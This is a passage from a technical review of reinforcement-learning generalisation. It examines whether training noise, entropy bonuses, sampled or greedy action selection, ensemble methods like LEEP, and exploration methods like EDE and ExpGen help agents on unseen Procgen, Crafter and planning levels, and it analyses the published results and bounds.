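If training noise helps by making the final policy more random, agents with more random policies should do better on new levels. *Rogue-Gym* offers some evidence. In its game, the agent explores a dungeon and earns points for gold and for each staircase it goes down. Kanagawa and Kaneko trained several versions of PPO, all with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and tested them in 1,000 new dungeons.

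With ten training dungeons, most versions ended up worse in new dungeons than an agent acting at random. The two exceptions used L2 regularisation and a β-VAE, a network that learns a compact description of the image. Their policies were also the most random. In the other versions, entropy and test performance fell together during training.

But two results did not fit this pattern. Agents with L2 regularisation did better after training on 40 dungeons than on 20, although their entropy was about the same. The β-VAE agents were about as random as the L2 agents but scored much lower. Kanagawa and Kaneko concluded that randomness mattered but was not the only factor.

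Even the first half of that conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because they never changed the entropy on its own. An agent that has memorised a dungeon is sure of what to do there, so memorisation could lower both its entropy and its score in new dungeons. In that case, making the policy more random would not fix the memorisation.

Two agents played the same new dungeon, where the player starts close to some gold. An agent that had memorised ten dungeons moved left with a probability of 85% and towards the gold with a probability of 0.1%. It got stuck in a passage and scored 0.6 on average over ten attempts. An agent trained on 40 dungeons with L2 regularisation scored 504, yet it moved towards the gold only 1% of the time. Its advantage came mostly from reaching the stairs repeatedly, which takes much more than varying the first move.

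In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained PPO with and without an entropy bonus on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking on two legs. They tested the agents with noisy sensors, noisy movements, or changes to things like the robot's mass, friction and gravity. They ran each training setting 12 times.

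The agents with the entropy bonus usually did better, sometimes by a large margin. Agents without the bonus often did better too when their network had 16 units in each hidden layer instead of 64. The entropy bonus or a smaller network usually worked best in any one test, but no method worked consistently across tasks and kinds of disturbance. A smaller network has no obvious connection with random behaviour, so the success of both suggests that the bonus may help partly by discouraging an overly specialised policy.

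### Why might training noise help?

Researchers have offered three explanations: noise makes the policy easier to optimise, leaves the agent with a more random policy, or exposes the agent to more of each level.

The optimisation account goes back to *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), by Ahmed and colleagues. When a policy is almost deterministic, a small change to the network's weights can switch it from one action to another and cause a sudden drop in reward, whereas the reward changes more gradually if the policy is more random. Ahmed and colleagues found that higher entropy had this smoothing effect in some tasks but not all.

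That explains why an agent might learn its training levels more easily, but not directly why it would do better on new ones, since the CoinRun agents solved 99% of their training levels without extra noise. To improve results on new levels, the noise would have to lead the agents to a different solution that happened to work on more levels.

In *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, Song, Du and Jackson (2019) calculated two updates to the network at various points in training, one that would improve its results on the training levels and one that would improve its results on the test levels. They measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction. In CoinRun, taking random actions with a probability of 0.1 made the updates' directions more similar, and performance on new levels also improved.

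This is suggestive, but agreement between the updates doesn't reliably predict test performance. In one artificial task with more complicated rewards, the agreement fell steadily while test performance varied. Song and colleagues also found that the noise left the size of the network's weights roughly unchanged, whereas batch normalisation altered it, so the two seem to affect learning differently.

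The settings that work best with noise may differ from those that work best without it. In CoinRun, random actions narrowed the ranges of batch sizes (the amount of experience used for each update) and discount factors that worked well. In a maze task that required memory, however, random actions made high discount factors work better. If nobody retuned everything together in the original CoinRun experiments, this could be one reason noise combined poorly with other methods there, but this is a guess.

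Song and colleagues also explain how random actions in training can make the final policy more random. Suppose the agent makes a single decision with epsilon-greedy noise. If the learning algorithm treats the random action as one the agent chose, it makes every action that earned a positive reward more likely, including actions that had become very unlikely under the policy. When all the rewards are about equal, this is nearly the same as rewarding the policy for staying close to uniform.

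The simplest learning rule of this kind increases the log-probability of each action taken, in proportion to its reward. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the average update is zero when the better action's probability π satisfies

ε (r₁/2 − π (r₁ + r₂)/2) + (1 − ε) π (1 − π)(r₁ − r₂) = 0,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If the rewards are 1 and 0.9, the policy settles on the better action 72% of the time. If they are 1 and 0.1, it does so 99.4% of the time. Without the noise it would converge on the better action in both cases. Under this rule, epsilon-greedy noise during training has much the same effect as an entropy bonus, which adds the most randomness where the values are close.

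That could explain why the two kinds of noise gave similar improvements in CoinRun, but only if the algorithm learned from the random action. If the noise is part of the environment, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, the algorithm may record the action the agent chose rather than the random one. For a single decision, the noise then scales every update by 1 − ε and doesn't change which policy is best. In a longer task, the agent could still learn to keep away from ledges, where a random move might kill it.

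Comparing greedy and sampled evaluation of the same trained agents could show how much of the benefit of training noise comes from a more random final policy. If the benefit disappeared under greedy evaluation, randomness at test time would be the likely cause.

### Seeing more of each level

According to the coverage account, random moves take the agent away from its usual route, so it learns what to do in places it would otherwise never visit. In a new level it will make mistakes and end up in similar places. An agent that has only followed the best route will not have learned how to recover.

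*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates this with a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner. In the test, only the start changes, to the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent stores a separate value for every action in every square, so it can't succeed by recognising that two squares look alike.

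They compared epsilon-greedy exploration with a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log t / N(s, a) ).

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts the agent's earlier tries of a in s, and c sets the strength of the second term, which is large for actions with a low count. After 1,000 training episodes, both agents performed the training task perfectly. From the new starting point, the UCB agent was reliably optimal, while the epsilon-greedy agent did worse and its results varied a lot between runs.

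Jiang and colleagues gave the epsilon-greedy agent generous tuning, trying ten settings for each method and keeping the one with the best test results. But the agent's random moves are independent, so they rarely take it far. Once it has learned to head straight for the goal, it needs four random moves in the same direction to go directly to the test corner by accident. At ε = 0.1, this happens at the start of about one episode in 2.6 million. The agent wanders mostly early in training, before it has learned where the goal is.

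This is consistent with a known bound for Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment. In that bound, the time needed to learn every value accurately is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits its least-visited state-action pair. Noise that mostly sends the agent back to familiar squares does little to reduce that time.

For games with images, where counting visits is impractical, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble). It trains several predictors of the return side by side. Each predicts a whole range of possible returns for an action, and EDE measures how much the predictors disagree with one another. During training the agent takes the action with the highest value of

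Q(s, a) + φ σ(s, a),

where σ is the disagreement and φ sets its weight. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9 and disagreements of 0.02 and 0.3, an agent with φ = 1 picks the second. An epsilon-greedy agent would almost always pick the first, however little it knew about the other.

Procgen is a collection of procedurally generated games that became a standard test for this problem after CoinRun. With 25 million training steps and five runs per game, EDE's median score on Procgen's full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-learning method it builds on. A variant of epsilon-greedy noise that repeats each random action for several steps improved QR-DQN only marginally.

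On Crafter, a survival game that requires long-term planning, EDE scored 11.7% after a million steps. Rainbow, an established method that differed from EDE only in its exploration, scored 4.3%, and PPO scored 4.6%. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters as EDE scored 12.1%.

These are large gains from changing only how the agent explores, but they combine faster learning with better generalisation. Jiang and colleagues measure the score on new levels after a fixed amount of training, so an agent that only learns faster also counts as generalising better. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so there is no limited training set to memorise, and the result there is evidence of faster learning. The small grid separates the two benefits more cleanly, because both agents had mastered the training task.

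EDE's exploration needs to target uncertainty that exploring can reduce. Two situations in different levels can look the same but lead to different returns, and more exploration won't tell the agent which level it is in. EDE tries to exclude this kind of uncertainty by using only the disagreement between its predictors. When Jiang and colleagues used an ensemble that did not separate the two kinds, the agent did worse than one with ordinary exploration.

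Weltevrede and colleagues applied the coverage idea in *Explore-Go* (2024) by starting each training episode with a period of pure exploration, after which the agent learns to solve the task from wherever it has ended up. They argue that this can help even in situations the agent could never have reached during training, because learning from more varied states produces a policy that generalises better. The random starts in Zhang and colleagues' mazes worked in a similar way but brought only a modest improvement, so variety within a few levels can't always make up for having so few.

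### Acting on what training has left unknown

Wider coverage can narrow the posterior over possible environments, but it doesn't determine how the agent should act when several remain. The EDE experiments rest on the assumption that a single policy is optimal in every environment. If so, enough learning would remove the need to guess, but the agent would still have to act before it found that policy.

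Exploring the training levels more thoroughly may also not give the agent the knowledge it lacks. The robot zookeeper could visit every corner of its training zoos and still misread the map of a new one. Similarly, the agent in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game failed on new pictures even though it had nothing left to explore in training.

So a better score after noisy training is weak evidence that an agent can cope with uncertainty. An experiment has to vary the noise in training and in testing independently to separate what the agent learned from how it acts in the test.

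Zhao and colleagues did this for a simulated walking robot. They added random disturbances to its movements but didn't change the robot or its surroundings. The table gives the average return, with a column for each amount of noise in the test.

| Noise in training | Test: none | Test: 0.2 | Test: 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| 0.2 | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |

When the test included noise of 0.2, the agent trained without noise lost 43% of its return, while the agent trained with noise lost only 15%. Without noise in the test, the two did about equally well. Training with noise had taught the robot to keep its balance when its movements went slightly wrong, but had not otherwise made it walk better.

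The robot was in a familiar environment, so random actions had no mistake to correct and could only do harm. In an unfamiliar level, they might free a stuck agent, and training with them would reduce the harm they do. An engineer who plans to use random actions after training therefore has good reason to train with them too, even if the agent learns nothing about new levels from them.

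## Should a trained agent sample its actions at test time?

Greedy evaluation always takes the most probable action. Comparing it with sampled evaluation on the same trained network isolates the effect of randomness at test time, because what the agent has learned is the same in both cases.

Keshari made this comparison on eight Procgen games. He trained six PPO agents per game for 8 million steps on 200 levels and tested each agent both ways on 100 new levels. Each agent had 15 actions and saw only the current picture. As a baseline, he scored uniformly random play on the same levels. The table gives average scores on the new levels.

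| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but half as much when they acted greedily. This happened with all six agents. Heist gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and nothing otherwise, so the scores imply that random play completed about 32% of the new levels, the sampled agents 29% and the greedy agents 5%. In coinrun, only the sampled agents were clearly better than random play.

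Greedy evaluation did better for all six agents in fruitbot and for five of the six in bossfight. The differences in the other three games were within the noise.

### Is the greedy agent going round in circles?

When two actions are nearly tied, greedy evaluation always picks the one the agent slightly prefers. Keshari suggests that the agent may then keep repeating a failing sequence of moves, while random play would eventually reach the goal. He calls this plausible but did not isolate it, for instance by counting how often an agent returned to the same position.

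The pattern across games fits this explanation. An agent can loop only if it sees the same picture again. In miner and heist, little moves unless the player does, so a blocked agent can see the same picture indefinitely. In starpilot and fruitbot, the scenery scrolls past whatever the agent does, and greedy evaluation did about as well or better. Exact loops are possible because Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues made the outcome of every action deterministic in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so a greedy agent that returns to an earlier state will repeat everything it did from there.

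Whether sampling works better than acting greedily also depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose a level has ten junctions with two possible moves each. At every junction the agent gives one move a probability of 60%, and that move has a 90% chance of being the right one. A greedy agent gets through all ten junctions 35% of the time. If a wrong move only leads back to the junction, a sampling agent with enough time always gets through, after an average of 17.5 tries across the ten junctions. If a wrong move ends the game, the sampling agent gets through only 0.4% of the time.

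Keshari considered a second explanation, which is that several of Procgen's 15 actions often do the same thing. If a policy gives 20% probability to each of three actions that move left, and 25% to one that moves up, greedy evaluation chooses "up" even though the total probability of moving left is 60%.

To test this, he added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. This changed the agent's choice on 38% of steps in miner and 73% in heist, but the scores didn't improve in either game. It didn't do significantly better than ordinary greedy evaluation in any of the eight games. So the splitting of probability among equivalent actions probably isn't the main problem, although his grouping was imperfect and may have merged actions that differ in some situations.

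### Unfamiliar levels or unfinished training?

In the account of Ghosh and colleagues, a greedy agent gets stuck because what it learned in training is wrong for the new level. It should then do well on its training levels. Keshari's agents did not, as these scores on the training levels show:

| Game and training steps | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, 8 million | 1.24 | 7.48 | 1.21 |
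| Coinrun, 8 million | 2.94 | 5.74 | 3.76 |
| Heist, 8 million | 3.54 | 4.42 | 1.16 |
| Heist, 25 million | 3.54 | 6.94 | 3.55 |

The greedy miner agents did no better than random play, even on levels they had trained on. The advantage of sampling over greedy play was about as large on training levels as on new ones, or larger. In miner, it was 6.3 points on training levels and 5.3 on new ones. Uncertainty about new levels therefore can't explain most of the advantage.

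The unfamiliarity of new levels may explain some of the score lost by acting greedily. In miner, greedy agents scored 16% as much as sampling agents on training levels and 10% as much on new ones. In heist after 8 million steps, the figures were 26% and 16%. The proportional loss is larger on new levels, but most of it also occurs on training levels.

Unfinished training is more likely to be the main cause. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommend 25 million steps for this version of the games, about three times as many as Keshari used. He also ran fewer copies of the game in parallel than usual and did not rescale the rewards, and he acknowledges that both choices probably weakened his agents.

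*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) shows that a barely trained network can do much worse than random play. The network learns to solve planning puzzles and is then tested on a kind it has never seen. On small problems about running a lift, choosing legal moves at random solved 88.3%, while the network solved 2.6% after one pass through its training data and 36.3% after full training. Even a barely trained network has consistent preferences, and following bad ones can be worse than choosing at random.

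Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps on starpilot, fruitbot and heist. On new levels, greedy evaluation scored slightly higher than sampling in starpilot (29.6 to 27.9) and fruitbot (22.8 to 21.0). In heist, the greedy agents improved on training levels but only reached the level of random play. It's unclear from these runs whether more training would fix the problem, because Keshari also increased the number of parallel games from 16 to 256. The longer runs therefore updated the network only about 381 times, compared with 1,953 times in the shorter ones, although each update used more data.

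More training might also fix it, but slowly. PPO improves the policy with its actions sampled, and an agent that samples soon gets past a junction where it slightly prefers the wrong move. At Keshari's discount factor of 0.999, wasting ten steps lowers the discounted value of a later reward by only 1%. Training therefore does little to correct a preference that would trap the agent under greedy evaluation.

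The longer heist runs also show that sampling may achieve little on new levels. It raised the success rate there from 9% to 30%, but random play completed 32%. The sampled agents completed 69% of training levels, so they had learned a lot that didn't carry over.

### What a policy's entropy reveals

Researchers sometimes use high entropy as a sign that an agent hasn't finished learning. With 15 actions, entropy can be at most log 15, or 2.71. Keshari set a threshold of 2.0, which flagged six of the eight games. In four of those six, agents that sampled their actions still played clearly better than random on new levels.

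This is partly because entropy includes randomness in choosing between identical actions, which accounted for between 32% and 66% of the entropy in each game.

Entropy doesn't predict whether sampling or greedy action selection will score higher, either. The agents' policies had almost the same entropy in miner and fruitbot (2.09 and 2.08), and the values were still close after Keshari merged equivalent actions in each state (0.72 and 0.70). Yet greedy evaluation greatly lowered the agents' scores in miner and raised them in fruitbot. High entropy is a reason to test both methods, since they can differ a lot only if the policy is far from deterministic.

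### Loops in planners that see everything

Planning problems test looping more directly, because the agent sees the full state and knows exactly what each action does. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) trains a network on small problems to estimate how far each state is from the goal. On larger problems, the agent moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. If two neighbouring states each have the lowest estimate among the other's neighbours, the agent moves back and forth between them forever.

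The planner was tested with and without a record of the states it had visited. With the record, it takes the best move that leads to a state it hasn't visited. The table shows how many problems the planner solved.

| Type of problem | Total | Greedy | Greedy with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Reward (collecting items in a grid) | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 41 | 24 | 30 |
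| Visitall (visiting cells in a grid) | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Four other types | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| All | 269 | 209 | 243 |

Since nothing else changed, the 34 extra solutions show that the greedy planner had been failing because of loops. But the record does not correct the estimates that caused the loops. On Logistics problems with known shortest solutions, the planner's solutions were almost ten times as long.

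The network had trouble with Logistics because it could not derive some facts that depend on combining others, such as which city a package is in when the package is inside a truck. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added such facts to each state's description, the planner solved 4 of the 28 problems without the record and all 28 with it.

They point out that random choices also help avoid cycles, but they left out randomness because it would obscure the results. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), by the same three researchers, compares sampling with recording visited states and taking the most probable move to an unvisited one. Sampling solved 179 of 220 problems, and the other method solved 192. With a second training algorithm, the totals were 173 and 193.

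The record did not always beat sampling. On Reward problems with the first algorithm, sampling solved 13 of 15 and the record solved 6. With the second algorithm, sampling solved 7 and the record solved 12. The experiment did not include greedy choice without a record, so it doesn't show how much sampling alone would gain.

A planner can also combine sampling with a rule that prevents cycles. Sampling alone can eventually get a planner out of a loop, but it may take many steps. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a sampling planner with and without such a rule. The rule raised the number of solved problems from 11 to 23 out of 40 in a grid with locked doors, but lowered it from 38 to 36 in a task of carrying balls between rooms. In the ball-carrying task, it still cut the average solution from 312 steps to 122.

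### Where greedy evaluation wins

Eysenbach and Levine observed that many papers on MaxEnt RL train a stochastic policy and then test its deterministic version. This makes sense if the entropy bonus only served to help the agent learn and the policy's most probable action is usually right.

In *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) tested a similar practice with PPO on eight Atari games. They trained five agents per game for 10 million steps, with a small entropy bonus, and compared eleven ways of choosing actions. The agents played the same games in training and testing, so the study did not test them on new levels.

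Greedy evaluation beat ordinary sampling in five of the eight games. Its average score was 3,894 in Qbert, compared with 2,405 for sampling, and 22,803 in KungFuMaster, compared with 13,740 for sampling. Greedy agents also won every game of Pong by the maximum margin. Jang and colleagues note that one bad move in Pong can lose a rally, so it resembles the junctions where a wrong move is fatal.

Sampling beat greedy evaluation in Breakout, by 205 to 154. An intermediate method scored 242. It squares each action's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. In KungFuMaster, raising the probabilities to the tenth power gave a score of 31,318, well above greedy evaluation. Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness helped some agents escape repetitive behaviour, but they did not test this. Picking the best of eleven methods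 after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit, and Jang and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of randomness on separate test runs.

Their explanation for why sampling lowered scores is less convincing. They found that the agents' value estimates were often too optimistic before unlikely actions, and they conclude that these errors caused the lower scores. But PPO doesn't use its value estimates to choose actions at test time. The scores fell because the unlikely actions were worse, though the errors may show that the agents had little experience with them.

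Jang and colleagues did not test SAC, and suggest that an agent trained to maximise entropy might lose less from sampling. Their results support greedy evaluation in some games but don't show that it is the right choice for such agents in general.

### What to check in a reported score

Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. The eleven that test their agents on new levels all sample the actions of their PPO-style agents, though in nine of them the evaluation code doesn't set this explicitly. If the published scores came from this code, the poor results of standard agents on new Procgen levels already include any benefit from sampling.

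A reader who wants to know what a score on new levels means should check four things:

- **How the agent chose its actions.** The code is more reliable than the name of a setting, since a test labelled "deterministic" may still sample. Scores under both methods are best.
- **What random play scores on the same levels.** In the experiments of Mangannavar and colleagues, random moves solved 99.7% of small Visitall problems but only 6% of large ones, so beating random play means little on some problems and a lot on others.
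- **The scores behind a generalisation gap**, which is the training score minus the score on new levels. Keshari's miner agents had a gap of 1.55 with sampling and only 0.61 with greedy evaluation, because the greedy agents did badly on both sets of levels.
- **Which agent and which levels produced the number.** Six of the eleven projects report a running average taken during training, which mixes several versions of the agent. The choice of levels matters too. When Keshari compared two network designs on new heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three random draws of levels, so a single draw could have made the difference look either significant or not.

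## What works better than the same noise everywhere?

Sampling actions can free an agent that is stuck, but it can also ruin a run that was going well. Neither ε nor τ depends on how uncertain the agent is about its current situation. An agent could instead act randomly only where its uncertainty is high. It could also remember which moves have failed, and then it may not need randomness at all.

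### How LEEP decides where to be random

A single network's confidence is a poor guide to its ignorance, since it can be sure of a wrong move. Several networks that learned from different data give a better indication, because they tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Jiang and colleagues' EDE used such disagreement to choose what to explore in training. Ghosh and colleagues use it to shape the policy that the agent follows in the test. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), has four steps:

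1. Draw several sets of levels from the training levels at random, with replacement, so that a set can include one level twice and leave out another.
2. Train a separate memoryless policy πᵢ on each set. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies with PPO.
3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from a combined policy π.
4. In the test, follow the combined policy.

The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the policies gives to each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

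π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ maxᵢ πᵢ(b | s), summed over all actions b.

Suppose there are three actions, and each of the four policies takes its most likely action with 98% probability and each of the other two with 1%. The table compares this rule with a simple average.

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four favour left, either rule | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Three favour left and one right, maximum | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% |
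| Three favour left and one right, average | 73.8% | 25.3% | 1% |

The agent acts almost deterministically where the policies agree and randomly where they don't. Under the maximum rule, one policy that disagrees with the other three has as much influence as they do together.

Each resampled set stands in for one draw from the posterior. If a set is as large as the original 200 levels, it contains about 127 distinct levels. When one policy plays a level from its own set, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other three has never trained on that level. LEEP can therefore measure during training how a policy responds to a level that is new to it.

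The penalty is α · D(πᵢ ‖ π), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D(πᵢ ‖ π) = Σ πᵢ(a | s) log( πᵢ(a | s) / π(a | s) ), summed over the actions a.

Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus, α · H(πᵢ), and a reward for choosing actions that the combined policy favours. The two effects cancel out where all the policies agree. Where they disagree, the penalty pushes each policy to divide its probability among the actions that the others prefer. The effect of LEEP's entropy bonus therefore depends on whether the policies disagree. Ghosh and colleagues set α to 1, a hundred times the entropy coefficient of 0.01 that is common in these games.

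### What the propositions guarantee

Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the sampled environments, each of which covers a whole set of levels. Proposition 6.1 gives a lower bound on the average return of any memoryless policy π across them:

(1/n) Σ J(π; Mᵢ) ≥ (1/n) Σ J(πᵢ; Mᵢ) − (C/n) Σ E[ √D(πᵢ ‖ π) ], with C = √2 · r_max / (1 − γ)².

Here r_max is the size of the largest reward, and the expectation is over the states that πᵢ visits in Mᵢ. If each πᵢ does well in its own environment and a single policy π can closely imitate all of them, then π does well on average.

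The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but C is about 14,142, so the bound is negative unless the average of √D is below 0.0071. Ghosh and colleagues say they weren't aiming for the tightest bound, and its use is as a guide to what to optimise.

Proposition 6.2 concerns any rule f that combines n policies into one and returns π when all n of them equal π. Suppose training finds the policies that maximise

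(1/n) Σ J(πᵢ; Mᵢ) − α Σ E[ √D(πᵢ ‖ f) ], with α at least C/n.

The combined policy is then the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. By Proposition 6.1, its return is at least the maximum of this objective. That maximum is at least the best memoryless policy's return, because setting all n policies equal to that policy incurs no penalty.

This result assumes that training finds the joint optimum, and it covers only the sampled environments, which may represent the posterior poorly. With four policies, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it also requires α to be at least 3,536, whereas LEEP uses α = 1. LEEP also penalises D instead of its square root, so it barely penalises small disagreements.

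LEEP also updates each policy as if the combined policy were fixed, which can change the actions the agent learns. In the earlier example, "switch 1" is best in the first environment, "switch 2" is best in the second, and a memoryless agent should stay. In the first environment, LEEP's penalty affects "switch 1" and "stay" equally, because the combined policy scales both probabilities by the same factor. The first policy therefore learns "switch 1" for its extra reward, whatever the value of α. The second policy likewise learns "switch 2", so the combined policy picks one of the two switches at random and loses half a point per step. In the same calculation, averaging the policies instead would lead both to stay once α exceeded about 2.1.

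The maximum rule always gives weight to an action that at least one of the policies favours, which helps the agent escape from mistakes. But a cautious action that none of them favours can still get a low probability.

### LEEP's results in video games

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. They trained on 200 levels per game and ran each method five times. Both LEEP's policies and the PPO agent they compared it with had an entropy bonus, so the experiment measures what LEEP adds beyond that bonus.

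On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball. It matched PPO in bigfish, with less variation between runs. Together, LEEP's four policies played as much as the single PPO agent but made four times as many updates.

When Ghosh and colleagues cut the number of training levels in a maze game to 50, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy. LEEP avoided this decline. PPO's entropy bonus evidently didn't stop it from learning a policy that did worse on new levels than acting at random.

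They also tested three variants in maze and heist:

- Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.
- Combining the policies by their average did worse than using the maximum.
- Distral, a similar method for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but didn't bring LEEP's improvement on new ones.

So the benefit doesn't come only from having several networks. But the variants don't show whether LEEP performs better because its randomness is in the right places or because it has more of it. The average rule is less random than the maximum rule whenever the policies split unevenly. Removing the penalty probably makes the policies less random too, since the penalty acts partly as an entropy bonus.

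The label-guessing game gives no reason to expect the maximum rule to beat the average rule by placing randomness better. If the policies' votes match the posterior, the average rule samples labels in proportion to their probabilities and the maximum rule guesses uniformly, so the two do equally badly.

A fairer test would raise PPO's entropy coefficient until its policy was as random on average as LEEP's, and then compare their scores. Ghosh and colleagues instead took PPO's other settings from earlier work and chose α from four values on the maze game.

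*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 Procgen games after 25 million steps. LEEP's average score on new levels was lower than PPO's in 13 of them. In miner, LEEP scored 1.1 and PPO scored 7.8. In starpilot, LEEP scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9. LEEP scored only 1.9 and 5.3 on the training levels of these two games, so it had failed to learn even those levels. A penalty tuned for mazes may have kept the policies too random, or each policy may have had too little experience.

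Zisselman and colleagues then trained LEEP and PPO for 50 million steps on ten of the games. LEEP did better in five, including all four from the original study. Where they couldn't reproduce LEEP's published scores, they used the published ones, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The results do suggest that LEEP has a real advantage in some games but none in many others.

### Exploring new places instead of randomising moves

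An agent may explore badly even when it is random in the right places. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with a wall directly behind it and the exit 20 squares ahead. If it steps forward or back with equal probability, its action entropy is at the maximum, but it needs 420 steps on average to reach the exit. An agent that always walks away from the wall has an action entropy of zero and needs only 20 steps.

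The steady walker scores higher on a different kind of entropy. If d(s) is the share of an episode that an agent spends in state s, then its state entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s), summed over the states s.

State entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. Maximising it rewards the agent for visiting more of the environment, whereas the entropy regularisation discussed so far rewards it for choosing actions unpredictably. The agent can explore widely without any randomness, for example by following the right-hand wall of a maze.

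Zisselman and colleagues based their method, ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), on this second kind of entropy. They train one policy only to explore, without the game's reward. Instead, the policy gets a larger reward at each step when the current picture differs more from the most similar pictures earlier in the episode. They also train ten ordinary PPO policies to maximise the game's reward.

In the test, each of the ten policies draws an action. If enough agree, the agent takes that action. If not, the exploration policy takes over for a short, random number of steps, which should bring the agent to a state where the ten agree again. The random length stops the agent from going back and forth between a state where the policies agree and one where they don't.

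The method depends on the exploration policy working on new levels. After training on 200 maze levels, the policy's exploration score was only 1.7% lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the score of a policy trained for reward was 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to explore has no reward locations to memorise. They don't explain why it also works so well when the walls are new.

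The table gives the average scores on new levels from ten runs.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

ExpGen completed 83% of new maze levels and 74% of new heist levels. To see how much purposeful exploration contributed, Zisselman and colleagues replaced it with random actions and kept the ten policies. The maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6. The agent still explored under the same conditions, so most of its advantage in mazes came from how it acted when uncertain.

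Exploring only when policies disagreed also worked better than pursuing exploration all the time. When Zisselman and colleagues trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward, it could beat PPO but never ExpGen.

ExpGen helped much less in other games. For each game, Zisselman and colleagues tuned the number of policies that had to agree. In five of the sixteen games they set it to one, which in effect turns exploration off. The five included starpilot, fruitbot and bossfight, where Keshari's greedy agents had done about as well as his sampling agents or better.

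They also warn that one wrong action can be disastrous in some tasks, so an agent should be careful about exploring at test time. They propose training several estimates of how good each action is and excluding actions that are dangerous according to all of them, but they didn't test this. The exploration policy does learn to avoid ending the episode, which in many games means staying alive, because it can then keep exploring. But it can only have learned to avoid dangers that it met in training. In a task like the binary trees, a single exploratory step near the goal would send the agent back to the start.

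### Why an agent with memory needs no randomness

The exploration policy in ExpGen uses a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next. This memory was essential for good exploration in mazes, where the agent has to keep track of where it has been, and it can also replace randomness entirely.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, worked out what an agent has to remember. For a history h of the episode so far and each possible environment M, they define

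b(M) = p(M | h, D) / p(M | D).

This ratio measures how much the episode has raised or lowered the probability of M since training. They prove that a policy that depends only on the current state and these ratios can achieve the highest expected return. The state and the ratios contain everything relevant to the agent's future, so the averaging argument for known environments also applies here, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

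Suppose the agent sees a picture whose three possible labels have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it names the first label and is wrong, b falls to 0 for the environments where that label is right and rises to 3.33 for the rest. The labels' probabilities become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The picture is the same, but the agent's input has changed, so it can eliminate the first label and name the second with probability 1.

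One of their examples is a driver who can take a main road or a side street that may be quicker. Suppose, for illustration, that the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street has a 60% chance of being clear and taking 10 minutes. Otherwise it is blocked, and the driver loses 6 minutes before getting back to the junction. The average journey times are:

- 30 minutes for a cautious driver who always takes the main road,
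- 26.3 minutes for a driver without memory who chooses the side street 55% of the time, the best rate for such a driver,
- 20.4 minutes for a driver who tries the side street once and remembers if it was blocked.

A driver without memory who always preferred the side street would never arrive if it was blocked.

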